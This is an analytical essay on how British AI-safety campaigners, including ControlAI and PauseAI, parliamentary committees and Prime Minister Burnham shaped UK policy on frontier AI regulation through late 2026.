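- In September, Labour's Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime. It would also require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

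In Britain, ministers largely decide which bills succeed. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Meetings don't prove influence, but ControlAI has mostly been persuading people who cannot introduce a government bill.

The campaign for Britain's Climate Change Act suggests that ControlAI might need more public pressure and competition between the main parties. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth began asking for a climate law that would bind the government, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. The Labour government announced a bill after 18 months and passed the Act in 2008. Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff, and the Conservative opposition also wanted a bill, which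 put pressure on Labour. ControlAI has recruited politicians quickly for its size, but it has less public pressure behind it, and the main opposition party is not competing to regulate AI.

### PauseAI and Google DeepMind

PauseAI's British branch has put pressure on Google as well as the government. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, Google and 15 other companies made voluntary promises about frontier AI, including to explain what part, if any, outside bodies such as governments played in assessing their models' risks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later.

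On 30 June about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and staged a mock trial of the company. In August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The commitments were voluntary, so the politicians could only embarrass the company.

As many politicians signed the letter as people joined the protest, but many of the signatories may already have supported the cause. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, signed the letter and is also one of the leaders of the ControlAI campaign. Adding the letter's signatories to the campaign's supporters would therefore count some people twice.

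When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it said it had given early access to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The letter may have encouraged this, but the institute had been testing other companies' models before release since 2024, so Google may just have been following those companies' example.

### Parliament's calls for a law

On 14 September 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs and peers called for an AI bill and a new regulator, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026). Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the proposed prohibitions extend to developing very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, and that the committee left the details to a public consultation.

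Sobel chairs that committee, so its report is weaker evidence that ControlAI's ideas have spread than it first appears. But he could not have written it alone. The committee received more than 70 written submissions, and most of its report is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions.

In November the Commons business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a regulator that can pause dangerous training and block a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The proposal is much closer to what safety campaigners want than the transparency laws in California and New York are.

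Ministers replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late. They did not commit to an AI bill, a new oversight body or a legal basis for the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

### What Burnham proposed

Ten days later Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a transcript in which the prime minister sets out four principles:

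- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis when Britain hosts the group's summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. He accepted that the cybersecurity bill already before Parliament would not fully deal with AI, but gave no timetable for another bill.

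His language had changed a good deal in ten weeks, but the law had not. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that in September Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control.

| Stage | Britain in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agenda | The AI minister attends Cabinet, and the prime minister will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI |
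| Bill | Sobel has introduced a bill and proposed an amendment, but the government has no AI bill of its own |
| Passage | Parliament has passed no law specifically for frontier AI developers |
| Enforcement | Regulators apply general laws, such as those on data protection, and companies let the AI Security Institute test models voluntarily |

Putting international agreement first could also give Trump influence over British law. The United States belongs to the G20, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If Burnham waits for an agreement that includes the United States, he may get none, or one too vague to require legislation. But he has said that governments might have to act before the summit, which leaves him room to go ahead without Trump.

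### What changed Burnham's position

The change of prime minister does not fully explain the new language. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports Burnham's admission that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet". The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's view that AI was "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. Still, a new leader may have been easier to persuade than one who had spent two years defending the delay.

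Incidents better explain the speech. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. He also said the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. But he had already promised in September to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reported. The November attack can explain his urgency but not the September promise, which followed the attack on Hugging Face and the AI executives' call for a slowdown.

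Burnham told MPs that his intervention came from the AI Security Institute and from talks with other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had said intervention was needed. He had spoken to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days earlier. Politicians don't always know or admit who influenced them, and ControlAI's supporters in Parliament may have made it easier for him to speak out. But his principles are closer to the business committee's proposals than to ControlAI's, since they include independent checks and incident reporting but no ban on superintelligence.

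Public support for AI regulation probably mattered less than the issue's salience. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of British adults said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, but ministers still delayed the bill. Burnham now says it is "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI has grown since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He gave no measure of that growth, and he may have meant AI's importance to officials as much as to voters.

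Advocates have a stronger claim to indirect influence through the AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak set up in 2023 after meeting with them. It now has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Three years after it was founded, its staff sent a warning letter to a prime minister from another party, who trusted it enough to read it aloud to Parliament.
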